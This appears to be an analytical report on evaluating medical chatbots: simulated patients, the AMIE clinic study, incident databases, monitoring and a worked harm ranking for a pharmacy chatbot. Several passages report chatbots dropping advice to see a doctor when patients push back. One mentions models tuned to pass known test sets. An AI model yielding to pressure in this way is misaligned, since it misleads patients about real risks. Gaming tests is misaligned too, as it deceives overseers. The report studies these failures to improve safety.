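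Simulated patients are still useful for finding failures. If a chatbot drops its advice to see a doctor when a simulated patient objects, it has a fault that the developer should fix. But the simulation can't show how many real patients would encounter that fault or act on the resulting answer.

### Models that ask questions

If patients leave out symptoms, the model could ask for them, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper argues that most tests of models skip much of the work of taking a history, because they begin after someone has put the patient's story in order.

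*SymptomAI* (2026) tested the remedy in a randomised study using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. One group used a version that let them decide what to mention. Other groups used versions that interviewed them, for instance with a fixed set of questions or with freedom to skip irrelevant ones. Versions that drew out more information diagnosed more accurately. This is good evidence that asking questions helps the model, but it doesn't show that people then made better decisions.

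People also seem to like being asked questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to seek context. Participants brought their own health questions and found the context-seeking version more helpful. Their ratings don't measure whether the advice was good, and a patient may enjoy a conversation that ends in bad advice.

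Simply telling a model to ask questions can make its diagnoses less accurate, as happened in MediQ, an earlier benchmark cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). Asking about the wrong things helps little. Timing also matters. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a patient who types only "I feel dizzy". A long reply that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and questions leaves the patient unsure what to do now. A short safety warning and a question about weakness on one side of the body would be clearer, because the answer could determine whether the patient should call an ambulance.

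There is little evidence on people using the newest models outside supervised settings such as the clinic study of Google's AMIE. Kopka and Feufel (2026) tried to improve ChatGPT's advice on seeking care by using better prompts, but they leave the effect on users' decisions to future studies. A larger trial than Oxford's has finished in China. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants between April and July 2025 and compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Its results will be a useful check on Oxford's, although they too will cover models from 2025 or earlier.

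### Whether people notice wrong advice

Patients can protect themselves only if they recognise bad advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know who had written each answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and were similarly willing to act on them. Reactions varied more in *But it sounded confident*, where participants were very sceptical of the wrong advice in some scenarios and often agreed with it in others. A single detection rate for all errors would therefore be misleading.

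Fluent writing may make wrong answers harder to detect. *When fluency outpaces provenance* and *Why we believe chatbots* both argue that readers mistake polish and confidence for reliability. This is plausible, and one Oxford participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But both papers rely on earlier research on trust, and neither measures how much fluency raises the chance that someone follows a wrong answer.

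Surveys suggest that many people act on chatbots' health advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that about 48% of 63 chatbot users had followed the advice and 19% had cross-checked it. Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide* reports a King's College London survey in which 21% of people who sought health advice from chatbots said something in it had discouraged them from seeking professional help. Neither figure measures how often the advice was wrong, and some of the 21% may have avoided an unnecessary appointment.

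*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* comes closer to providing the evidence needed for a ranking. Participants chose a level of care, consulted either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and then chose again.

| Cases | Correct before and after ChatGPT | Correct before and after Ada |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.8% → 54.2% | 53.2% → 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% → 90.9% | 63.6% → 81.8% |
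| Non-emergencies that need a doctor | 83.8% → 85.7% | 82.8% → 83.4% |
| Self-care | 16.3% → 8.1% | 13.1% → 36.9% |

ChatGPT seems to have had no effect overall, but the rows suggest that it made people more cautious, as they recognised fewer self-care cases and perhaps more emergencies. The rise for emergencies is not statistically significant, and the percentages are consistent with only 22 answers per group. If the rise is real, a developer who cares mainly about missed emergencies would value it highly, although it does not show in the first row.

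The study also recorded how people responded to Ada's right and wrong advice. Of 29 people who chose correctly and then got wrong advice, eight (28%) switched to a wrong choice. Of 170 who chose wrongly and then got right advice, 63 (37%) switched to the correct one. People mostly stuck with their first opinion, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice.

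### The chance of acting as part of the ranking

These two rates give a rough estimate of missed emergencies. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with an emergency, 640 already intend to seek emergency care. If the model falsely reassures everyone, 28% of the 640, or about 180 people, decide not to go. If it answers correctly, 37% of the other 360, or about 130 people, decide to go. False reassurance therefore keeps about 310 more of the 1,000 people away from emergency care than a correct answer would.

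The estimate is crude because the 28% rests on 29 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 47%, the rates come from a symptom checker rather than a language model, and most of the cases were not emergencies. It still shows that a developer has to count people who would have stayed at home anyway, because a better answer from the model might have changed their minds.

Patients are probably more likely to act on some failures than others. An answer that recommends paracetamol but omits the maximum dose contains nothing that would alert the reader. An answer that recommends an invented drug may send the patient to a pharmacist, who can't find it. False reassurance is also easy to act on, because the patient only has to do nothing. These are inferences, because the experiments show that people catch some wrong advice and miss some, but don't directly compare omissions with odd claims.

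The chance that patients act on an answer often won't change the ranking. Suppose they act on 90% of answers with a missing dose limit and 30% of answers with an invented drug. Other things being equal, the omission is then three times as harmful, whereas severity weights and trigger shares can differ by a factor of 1,000. The chance of acting matters most when two failures otherwise rank close together, or when someone else nearly always catches one of them. A developer can start with a range such as 30% to 90% and pay for a trial only where the ranking changes within that range.

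### What testing with people costs

Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, for 2,400 responses. This total excludes the doctors who wrote the scenarios, the researchers' time and the recruitment platform's fees, which together probably cost far more. Even so, a developer who already pays physicians to grade thousands of answers can afford studies of this size.

A developer can study how people respond to a failure by showing volunteers a prepared wrong answer about a fictional patient, asking what they would do, and correcting the answer afterwards. This is cheaper than waiting for failures to occur naturally. If a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, a developer needs about 5,000 conversations to see how 100 people respond to it. With prepared answers, about 100 responses per failure would estimate the chance of someone acting on the wrong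 answer to within 10 percentage points. Testing twenty failures would take 2,000 responses and cost about £2,400 in fees at the Oxford rate. The same design could compare how people respond to omissions and odd claims, or to fluent and clumsy wrong answers.

Trials that count injuries are far more expensive. Advisory Board (2026) quotes John Mafi, a primary-care physician at UCLA Health, who wants a controlled trial showing that benefits outweigh harms before companies release tools that affect life-and-death decisions. If serious harm occurred in one user in 10,000, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of that rate. Doctor visits and treatment delays are much more common, so a trial could measure either more easily.

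A deployed product can also record what users plan to do next. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. Symptomate offers both a questionnaire and a language-model chat, and it records the care users say they will seek. Users chose the format themselves, so differences between the two could reflect who chose each one, and people don't always do what they say they will. But these users came to ask about symptoms for their own reasons, and a question at the end of a session is easy to add.

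## Supervised deployments, incident reports and monitoring

Volunteers who read about a fictional patient have nothing at stake, so even a good trial with them doesn't show what happens when the user is ill. Doctors have watched a chatbot talk to real patients in a clinic. Once a chatbot is released, evidence comes from incident reports and the developer's own monitoring.

### The AMIE clinic study

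*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Patients of a primary-care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, then listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, as Google announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

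A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if someone was in immediate danger, if the chat was seriously upsetting the patient, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 also saw their doctor. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

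The March 2026 preprint reports only three such remarks, but it describes them. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. Without a supervisor, the first patient would have missed a question and the second a warning that a physician thought they needed, and neither chat would have contained a false statement to alert them.

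Stops are a poor measure of failure because a supervisor who will speak to the patient in a few minutes has little reason to interrupt. The six corrections in 98 conversations, or about 6%, better indicate how often a physician wanted to change something, although most of the changes may have been minor.

### What no stops in 98 conversations can show

There were no stops in 98 conversations, so very frequent dangerous behaviour is unlikely in this setting. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would probably not have appeared.

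The 3% limit is too low because the researchers changed the model halfway through. AMIE was responding too slowly, so after 50 conversations they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but each model was used in only about 50 conversations, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

The limits also apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so the study does not estimate how often AMIE misses emergencies. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental-health complaints, people whose records did not list English as their main language, and anyone who had only a phone.

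This screening did not catch every case. Two of the 114 patients wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental-health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit. A company that excludes a topic based on a user's first message should expect to miss some cases too.

Because patients knew a physician was watching, they were probably less inclined to challenge AMIE or press it with claims from the internet, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulated conversations about sleep apnoea, chatbots dropped their advice to see a doctor when patients resisted it.

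One patient became anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis, and this harm came to light only at the appointment. The patient's doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful", according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The supervisor had not stopped the conversation, and lymphoma may well have been a reasonable possibility to mention.

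Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, which had no comparison group and so could not show whether patients would have done better or worse without AMIE. The researchers concluded that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

### Lighter forms of supervision

Live supervision took one physician per conversation, which no company could afford for millions of users. Brodeur and colleagues describe cheaper arrangements. A physician must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by Alan Health, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor every reply from Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and designs them to hand patients over to nurses.

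Whether 15 minutes is fast enough depends on the failure. A physician can still correct bad advice about booking an appointment, but by then a patient told to take a double dose may have swallowed it.

An older study from Mass General Brigham, *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, reports that 7% of AI-drafted replies to patients would have been unsafe if doctors had sent them unedited. The models have changed since then, so the figure is mainly a reason to measure the current rate before removing the reviewer.

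### Reports to the FDA

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines 266 of these reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Problems with how people used the devices made up only 7%, but were about four times as likely to involve harm.

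*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a newer count, covers 691 devices. The FDA had received 489 reports about 36 of them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The lack of reports about the other 655 doesn't mean they are safe, because someone has to notice the harm, connect it with the software and write to the FDA. If a program fails to mark a tumour on a scan, for example, the patient and doctor may never learn of the error.

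A large number of reports can be equally misleading. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a home blood-glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many came from users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. The database records what happened to the patient but doesn't establish that the device caused it.

It also does not record how often people use each device. If one device had 275 reports from 10 million uses and another had 20 from 10,000, the second would have about 70 times as many reports per use.

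General chatbots are largely missing from such databases because they are not medical devices. If ChatGPT told someone having a heart attack to rest, the FDA's count would probably not include the incident.

### Patients harmed after chatbot advice

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors who reported the case never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning.

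Families have also sued OpenAI over suicides. Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests* reports that the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. An allegation is weaker evidence than a medical diagnosis, but a lawsuit may force a company to disclose the conversation, which was not available in the bromide case. Even with the full conversation, a court would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to the death.

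One well-documented case shows that a failure can happen and may reveal a trigger nobody had considered. Few testers would have thought to ask about replacing salt. The developer can add the hazard to its log and write test cases for similar questions, such as whether one cleaning product or supplement can replace another.

Individual cases can't show how often a failure happens. Nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about replacing salt, how many got the same suggestion, or how many fell ill without telling a doctor about the chatbot. Unusual stories are also more likely to be published than ordinary ones, such as a patient with an infection who waited a day too long. Reports of good outcomes have the same limitations. For example, Fox News also ran a headline about a woman who says ChatGPT helped detect a cancer that doctors had missed.

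### ECRI's first place for chatbots

ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first in its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026). The list reflects its experts' judgement about which risks need attention now, not necessarily which problems are most frequent or severe. Every hazard on the list has to be preventable to some degree. The experts also consider severity, frequency, breadth, how hard the problem is to recognise and publicity, and any one of these can be enough to include a hazard.

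ECRI supports its top ranking of chatbot misuse partly with its own tests. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a chatbot that wrongly approved placing an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns. The error is dangerous, but operating-theatre staff would ask that question, not patients. ECRI also tested only general chatbots and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking gives developers a reason to investigate chatbots, but they can't use it to estimate exposure or a failure rate.

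### What to log

Drug trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators and manufacturers keep studying a drug once people are using it. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for applying the same practice to medical algorithms. Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. Chatbots need closer attention than drugs in one respect, because a company can change a chatbot overnight.

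A developer also knows the total number of conversations, which incident databases lack. To see what different kinds of monitoring would find, suppose a woman writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. The model recommends stretching and ibuprofen. Its reply contains nothing false but omits a possible blood clot, which could kill her if it travels to her lungs.

The log should contain the whole conversation in its original wording, the time, the language, and any safety message the product displayed. It should also record the model version, the developer's hidden instructions, and any documents or medical records the model used. Reviewers need the version to tell whether an update caused the failure, and without the medical records they might not know that the woman takes a contraceptive pill that raises her risk of a clot.

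The log still lacks everything she didn't mention and everything she did afterwards.

### Random review

Physicians can read a random sample of conversations to estimate the failure rate in actual use. They may also notice problems that nobody had listed, but they will see very few cases of any rare failure.

Reviewers can find omissions if they look for them. In the AMIE study, physicians who read the transcripts judged the questions about past illnesses inadequate in two of 98 cases, about family history in four, and about medicines in one. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence is true would approve the answer about the swollen calf.

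Reviewers also miss some failures, so a developer needs to know their detection rate, the share of real failures that they find. To estimate it, a developer can mix known failures into the sample or have two physicians read the same conversations separately. Suppose the first physician finds 20 failures, the second finds 15, and ten are the same. The first found ten of the second's 15, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds and a total of about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 failures. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimated total is probably too low, because both physicians are likely to miss the same subtle omissions.

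### Automated flags

Software can check every conversation for dangerous topics, such as chest pain, overdoses or suicide, and send flagged conversations to a physician. This finds rare cases that a random sample would miss.

Monitoring software works only if it detects the danger. In the swollen-calf conversation, neither side mentions a clot, so a search for that word finds nothing. A second language model might recognise the symptoms, but if it has the same knowledge gap as the first, it will approve the answer.

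The triage researchers found that ChatGPT Health's crisis messages appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they planned to hurt themselves. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*. If physicians reviewed only conversations that displayed such a message, they would mostly read the safer ones. They also have to read some unflagged conversations to find crises that didn't trigger a message.

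The model's own confidence is a poor indicator of errors, as it was in the psychiatric triage test. In the AMIE study, confidence was not associated with whether the diagnosis was right.

### User reports and patients who never return

A button for reporting bad answers is easy to add and lets users report failures they recognise, such as a refusal, a wrong phone number or a drug the pharmacist has never heard of. It misses failures that patients can't recognise, because a patient with a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot, may be pleased to hear that she only needs to stretch and may even rate the answer highly.

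Patients who never return are even harder to monitor. If one woman stops writing because her calf is better and another because she is in intensive care, their logs look identical, and a company that treats silence as satisfaction would count both as successes. Most chatbot companies can't check patients' medical charts, as researchers did in the AMIE study to confirm that two patients who missed their appointments had not come to harm.

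The developer can ask users a few days later whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. The sickest users are probably the least likely to reply, so the answers will make the product look safer than it is.

### Links to later care

Linking conversations to medical records could reveal the clot even if the woman never wrote again. If she was admitted to hospital three days later, a physician could reread the conversation and notice that the warning was missing. Linking would also reveal failures that looked harmless to a reviewer who had only the text.

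Brodeur and colleagues did this on a small scale. Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians used the patient's chart to decide on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis for 90% of patients and ranked it in its top three for 75%. However, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so some of the final diagnoses may be wrong.

Cotte and colleagues followed users of a symptom-assessment platform and compared the care these users intended to seek with the care they got (summarised in Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*). The study shows that researchers can record actions as well as intentions, although its favourable results may not carry over to chatbots.

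Linked records miss people who go to a hospital outside the system, die at home or recover without a diagnosis. Interpreting them also requires a comparison, because some patients end up in hospital after good advice. The records are also slow to arrive, so a company that releases a new model every two months may have replaced the one it is studying before it receives eight weeks of records.

### Retesting after every update

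A developer can get an answer much faster with a fixed test set, which is a collection of cases with known requirements. For example, the response to a patient with a swollen calf after a flight must mention a clot and recommend same-day care. The developer runs every case before releasing each change, including changes to the hidden instructions, safety filters and reference documents, because any of these can alter the advice even when the model stays the same.

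The US government launched the chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician and journalist, reports that the White House promised answers drawn only from official government sources. If an agency rewrites its page on a vaccine, the chatbot's answer may change that day. Gounder asked the chatbot 37 health questions around the launch, and someone could ask the same 37 again after each such rewrite.

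The developer should run each case several times and compare results case by case, because a new version can score higher overall and still fail a critical case.

A test set can't detect a failure that nobody wrote a case for. It also becomes less useful as developers tune the model to pass it, so some cases should be hidden from them. Cases from new incidents should be added, but the original cases have to stay so that the scores of old and new model versions remain comparable.

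Outside testers add some protection. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the ChatGPT Health triage test, told Fox News that no independent body evaluates these products before they reach the public.

### Deciding when to correct or withdraw a model

A team that has just spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The developer should therefore decide in advance which results require action. The rules might look like this, with invented thresholds:

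| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed answer that could have killed a patient | Search for similar conversations within a day, and show fixed emergency advice on that topic until the model is corrected |
| A new version fails a critical case that the old one passed | Do not release it |
| Severe failures in the random sample exceed one in 1,000 | Restore the previous version |
| The share of flagged conversations doubles in a week | Have physicians find out why |

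The first rule doesn't require withdrawing the whole product. With hundreds of millions of users, a potentially fatal answer will almost certainly occur eventually, and withdrawal would take good advice away from everyone else. The last rule requires an explanation first, because a flu outbreak can double the number of questions about breathing problems without any change in the model.

Thresholds don't help with failures that the developer doesn't measure. If reviewers never look for missing warnings, the recorded rate of missing warnings will stay at zero.

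### Published monitoring results

Developers publish little that would let outsiders judge their monitoring. For example, neither OpenAI's figures on flagged factuality issues nor the results of Utah's prescribing pilot include the share of errors that the monitors or physicians missed.

A useful report would state how many conversations physicians reviewed, how the company chose them, the failures at each level of severity, and the detection rate. Without the detection rate, a company can appear safer because it reviewed conversations less carefully and found fewer failures.

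### Privacy limits

The most useful monitoring needs the most personal data, because linking a conversation to a hospital admission requires knowing who the patient is. In the AMIE study, patients consented in writing, and hospital staff removed identifying details by hand before Google received the transcripts. The hospital can link a conversation to the patient's medical record before removing the names, but a company that removes the names first can no longer make the link.

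HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It often doesn't cover a chatbot that a patient uses directly. According to TechTarget, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifically called its new health tools HIPAA-compliant when they launched in January 2026, although Anthropic described its tools as "HIPAA-ready". Amazon's One Medical assistant was HIPAA-compliant. OpenAI promised not to train models on ChatGPT Health conversations, but reading them to check their safety is a different use, and users need to know whether it happens.

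EU and UK data-protection law treats health information as a special category, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process it. People who refuse consent or delete their chats will be missing from the sample. If most of them discussed suicide, abortion or drug use, the monitoring will be weakest on some of the most dangerous topics.

### Legal duties after release

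Legal duties after release, like those before it, depend mainly on whether the product is a medical device. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation and rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 require device manufacturers to report serious incidents within these time limits.

| Event | EU | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | 5 working days, if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
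| Death or unexpected serious deterioration | 10 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days | 30 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors less may have less to report. The EU and Great Britain reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to actively collect data on their devices and to report significant rises in less serious incidents. American rules rely more on complaints that reach the manufacturer, although the FDA can order follow-up studies of certain devices. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates. The plan must state what the manufacturer will change and how it will test each change.

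The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk systems throughout their life, but the EU has postponed this along with other high-risk rules. Another part of the Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, and report them without undue delay. The developer of a general chatbot may therefore have to report such incidents in Europe even if the chatbot isn't a medical device.

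In the United States and Great Britain, the device rules would not require such a report from the developer of a general assistant.

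## A worked ranking, and how it divides testing and review

A developer has to combine the terms of expected harm before using them to guide testing. The example below combines them for a pharmacy chatbot with 100,000 conversations a month. Every input is invented to illustrate the method.

### Five failures of a pharmacy chatbot

| Failure | Trigger share | Failure rate given the trigger | Chance the patient acts | Severity weight |
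|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Typing errors change a minor answer | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B. False or confused drug facts | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 10 |
| C. Missed emergency signs | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| D. Mishandled off-topic requests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E. Failure to ask about interactions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

In row C, 500 of the 100,000 conversations mention an emergency sign, such as chest pain that spreads to the jaw. The chatbot misses the danger in 100 of them, and 50 of those patients follow its advice. Each of the 50 counts as much as 100 minor harms, so the expected harm is 50 × 100 = 5,000. The same calculation for every row gives:

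| Failure | Failures a month | Failures that patients act on | Expected harm | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Emergencies | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 59.6% |
| E. Interactions | 500 | 250 | 2,500 | 29.8% |
| B. Drug facts | 200 | 80 | 800 | 9.5% |
| A. Typing errors | 300 | 90 | 90 | 1.1% |
| D. Off-topic requests | 250 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.03% |

Missed emergencies are the rarest of the five failures but cause about 60% of the harm. If the developer ranked the failures by how many patients act on them, the order would be E, A, B, C, D, and typing errors would come before missed emergencies. Xian and colleagues' pharmacy specification covers the other four failures but has no entry for emergency signs.

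### How the severity weights change the order

C ranks above E because the weights (100 and 10) make a missed emergency ten times as bad as a missed interaction, while patients act on only five times as many missed interactions as missed emergencies (250 against 50). E would rank above C if a missed emergency were judged less than five times as bad.

If the team used weights of 1, 3 and 9 instead of 1, 10 and 100, expected harm would be 50 × 9 = 450 for C and 250 × 3 = 750 for E, so interactions (E) would move to the top. The weights in the NOHARM study (1, 8 and 24) would also put interactions first, with 1,200 for C and 2,000 for E.

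Short scoring scales have the same problem. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. An impact of 5 means life-threatening harm or a system-wide failure. If the pharmacy team multiplied its acted-on failures by impact scores like these, C could at most tie with E, at 250 each, and only if emergencies scored 5 and interactions scored 1.

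*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that grouping numbers into "low", "medium" and "high" can also reverse a ranking. It considers a hypothetical threat with three features, each scored from 1 to 6, where 1–2 is low, 3–4 is medium and 5–6 is high. Suppose one threat scores 3, 3 and 3, and another scores 2, 4 and 6. Multiplying each threat's scores gives 27 and 48, so the second is worse. If the team replaces low, medium and high with 1, 2 and 3, the products become 8 and 6, and the first looks worse.

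The pharmacy team can settle the order of C and E without an exact weight by asking physicians whether they would accept six missed interactions to prevent one missed emergency. If they would, C comes first.

### Typing errors in emergency messages

Row A covers only typing errors that change a minor answer, but patients also misspell messages about chest pain. Suppose the failure rate of 0.20 for emergencies comes from tidy test messages, and the rate rises to 0.25 when a message contains typing errors. If 30% of emergency messages contain them, the additional harm is

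100,000 × 0.005 × 0.30 × (0.25 − 0.20) × 0.5 × 100 = 375,

which is more than four times the 90 for row A. It comes from fewer than four additional patients a month who act on a missed emergency.

Typing errors could make other failures more common too. If they raised E's failure rate from 0.05 to 0.06 and B's from 0.10 to 0.12, they would add another 150 to the harm from E and 48 to the harm from B. The total harm from typing errors would then be 663, with only 90 of it from minor answers.

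Rewording tests should therefore start with the severe cases. A tester with time to reword 200 messages would do better to choose ones about chest pain, overdoses and drug interactions than ones about hand cream. This matters even more if frightened or very ill people make more typing errors. If 60% of emergency messages contained such errors, the additional harm would double to 750.

The developer should add the 375 only if the original rate came from tidy messages. If the rate came from real conversations, which contain typing errors, the 5,000 already includes the 375.

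A rise of five percentage points is also hard to measure. With separate sets of tidy and misspelt emergencies, the team would need about 1,100 cases in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. Testing each emergency in both versions usually reduces that number, because differences between emergencies no longer add noise to the comparison.

### Dividing 2,000 test cases

Some published advice on testing medical software is already based on risk. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the failures of language-model features into six categories and recommends extensive testing for behaviour with serious consequences, such as guidance that influences clinical workflows. Xian and colleagues suggest converting each line of a specification into a few quantitative tests. A team with 2,000 test cases still has to decide how many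 to assign to each failure.

Neyman allocation is a standard way to make such a decision. Jerzy Neyman described it in 1934 for surveys that divide a population into groups, called strata. The surveyor takes more samples from strata that are large or whose members differ a lot, because those strata contribute most to the uncertainty of the overall result.

In the pharmacy example, each failure's trigger defines a stratum, and the team wants to estimate total expected harm. The number of test cases for failure h is

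n<sub>h</sub> = 2,000 × W<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>i</sub>S<sub>i</sub>

W is the harm that would result if the chatbot failed every time the trigger occurred. It equals conversations × trigger share × chance of acting × severity weight. S is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail test, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. S is largest when the model fails half the time, because the result of each test is then hardest to predict.

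| Failure | W | S | W × S | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Typing errors | 9,000 | 0.099 | 895 | 74 |
| B. Drug facts | 8,000 | 0.300 | 2,400 | 198 |
| C. Emergencies | 25,000 | 0.400 | 10,000 | 826 |
| D. Off-topic requests | 50 | 0.218 | 11 | 1 |
| E. Interactions | 50,000 | 0.218 | 10,897 | 900 |

(Rounding leaves one case over.)

E gets more cases than C, although it causes half as much harm, because an error in its estimated failure rate changes the total more. An error of one percentage point changes the total by 500 for E (interactions) but by only 250 for C (emergencies).

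The table below compares this split with two simpler ones. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for total harm, counting only the uncertainty in the failure rates.

| Split | A | B | C | D | E | Margin on a total of about 8,390 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to how often triggers occur | 1,263 | 84 | 21 | 211 | 421 | ±4,430 |
| Equal | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | ±1,470 |
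| Neyman | 74 | 198 | 826 | 1 | 900 | ±1,060 |

Allocating tests in proportion to real traffic does very badly because it leaves only 21 tests for emergencies. Equal allocation does much better. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, an online text on survey sampling, explains that it ensures a minimum level of precision for every stratum.

The Neyman split is as sensitive to the severity weights as the ranking is. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, emergencies would get 311 cases instead of 826, and typing errors would get 309.

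It also assumes that every test costs the same. *Stratified Sampling* (2025), a set of course notes, describes an "optimal" version that allows for different costs. The usual formula divides each stratum's W × S by the square root of the cost per case. If a physician needed four times as long to grade an emergency as any other case, the number of emergency cases would halve relative to the others.

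Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried a similar method on language models. They ran a cheaper model ten times on every question, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied in meaning, and used the groups to decide which of the stronger model's answers to label. For the same precision, this needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than choosing questions at random. The tests used academic and image questions with known answers, all of equal importance, so the reduction could be quite different for medical conversations in which a few failures cause most of the harm.

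### Guessing the failure rates before the tests

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates, which the team is trying to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes running a small pilot to estimate how much the results vary, then using the estimates to divide the rest of the budget. The paper applies this procedure to different wordings of the same question, but it works the same way for different failures.

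A small pilot can miss a failure entirely. Suppose the team tries ten cases of each failure. The chatbot misses 20% of emergencies, but it still has an 11% chance of passing all ten cases (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would give emergencies no further tests. For interactions, where the failure rate is 5%, the chance of this is 60%.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than equal allocation. An unlucky pilot can also waste tests by making a stratum look more variable than it is. *TS-Neyman* (2026) is meant to avoid both problems by updating the allocation as results arrive and choosing the next stratum partly at random.

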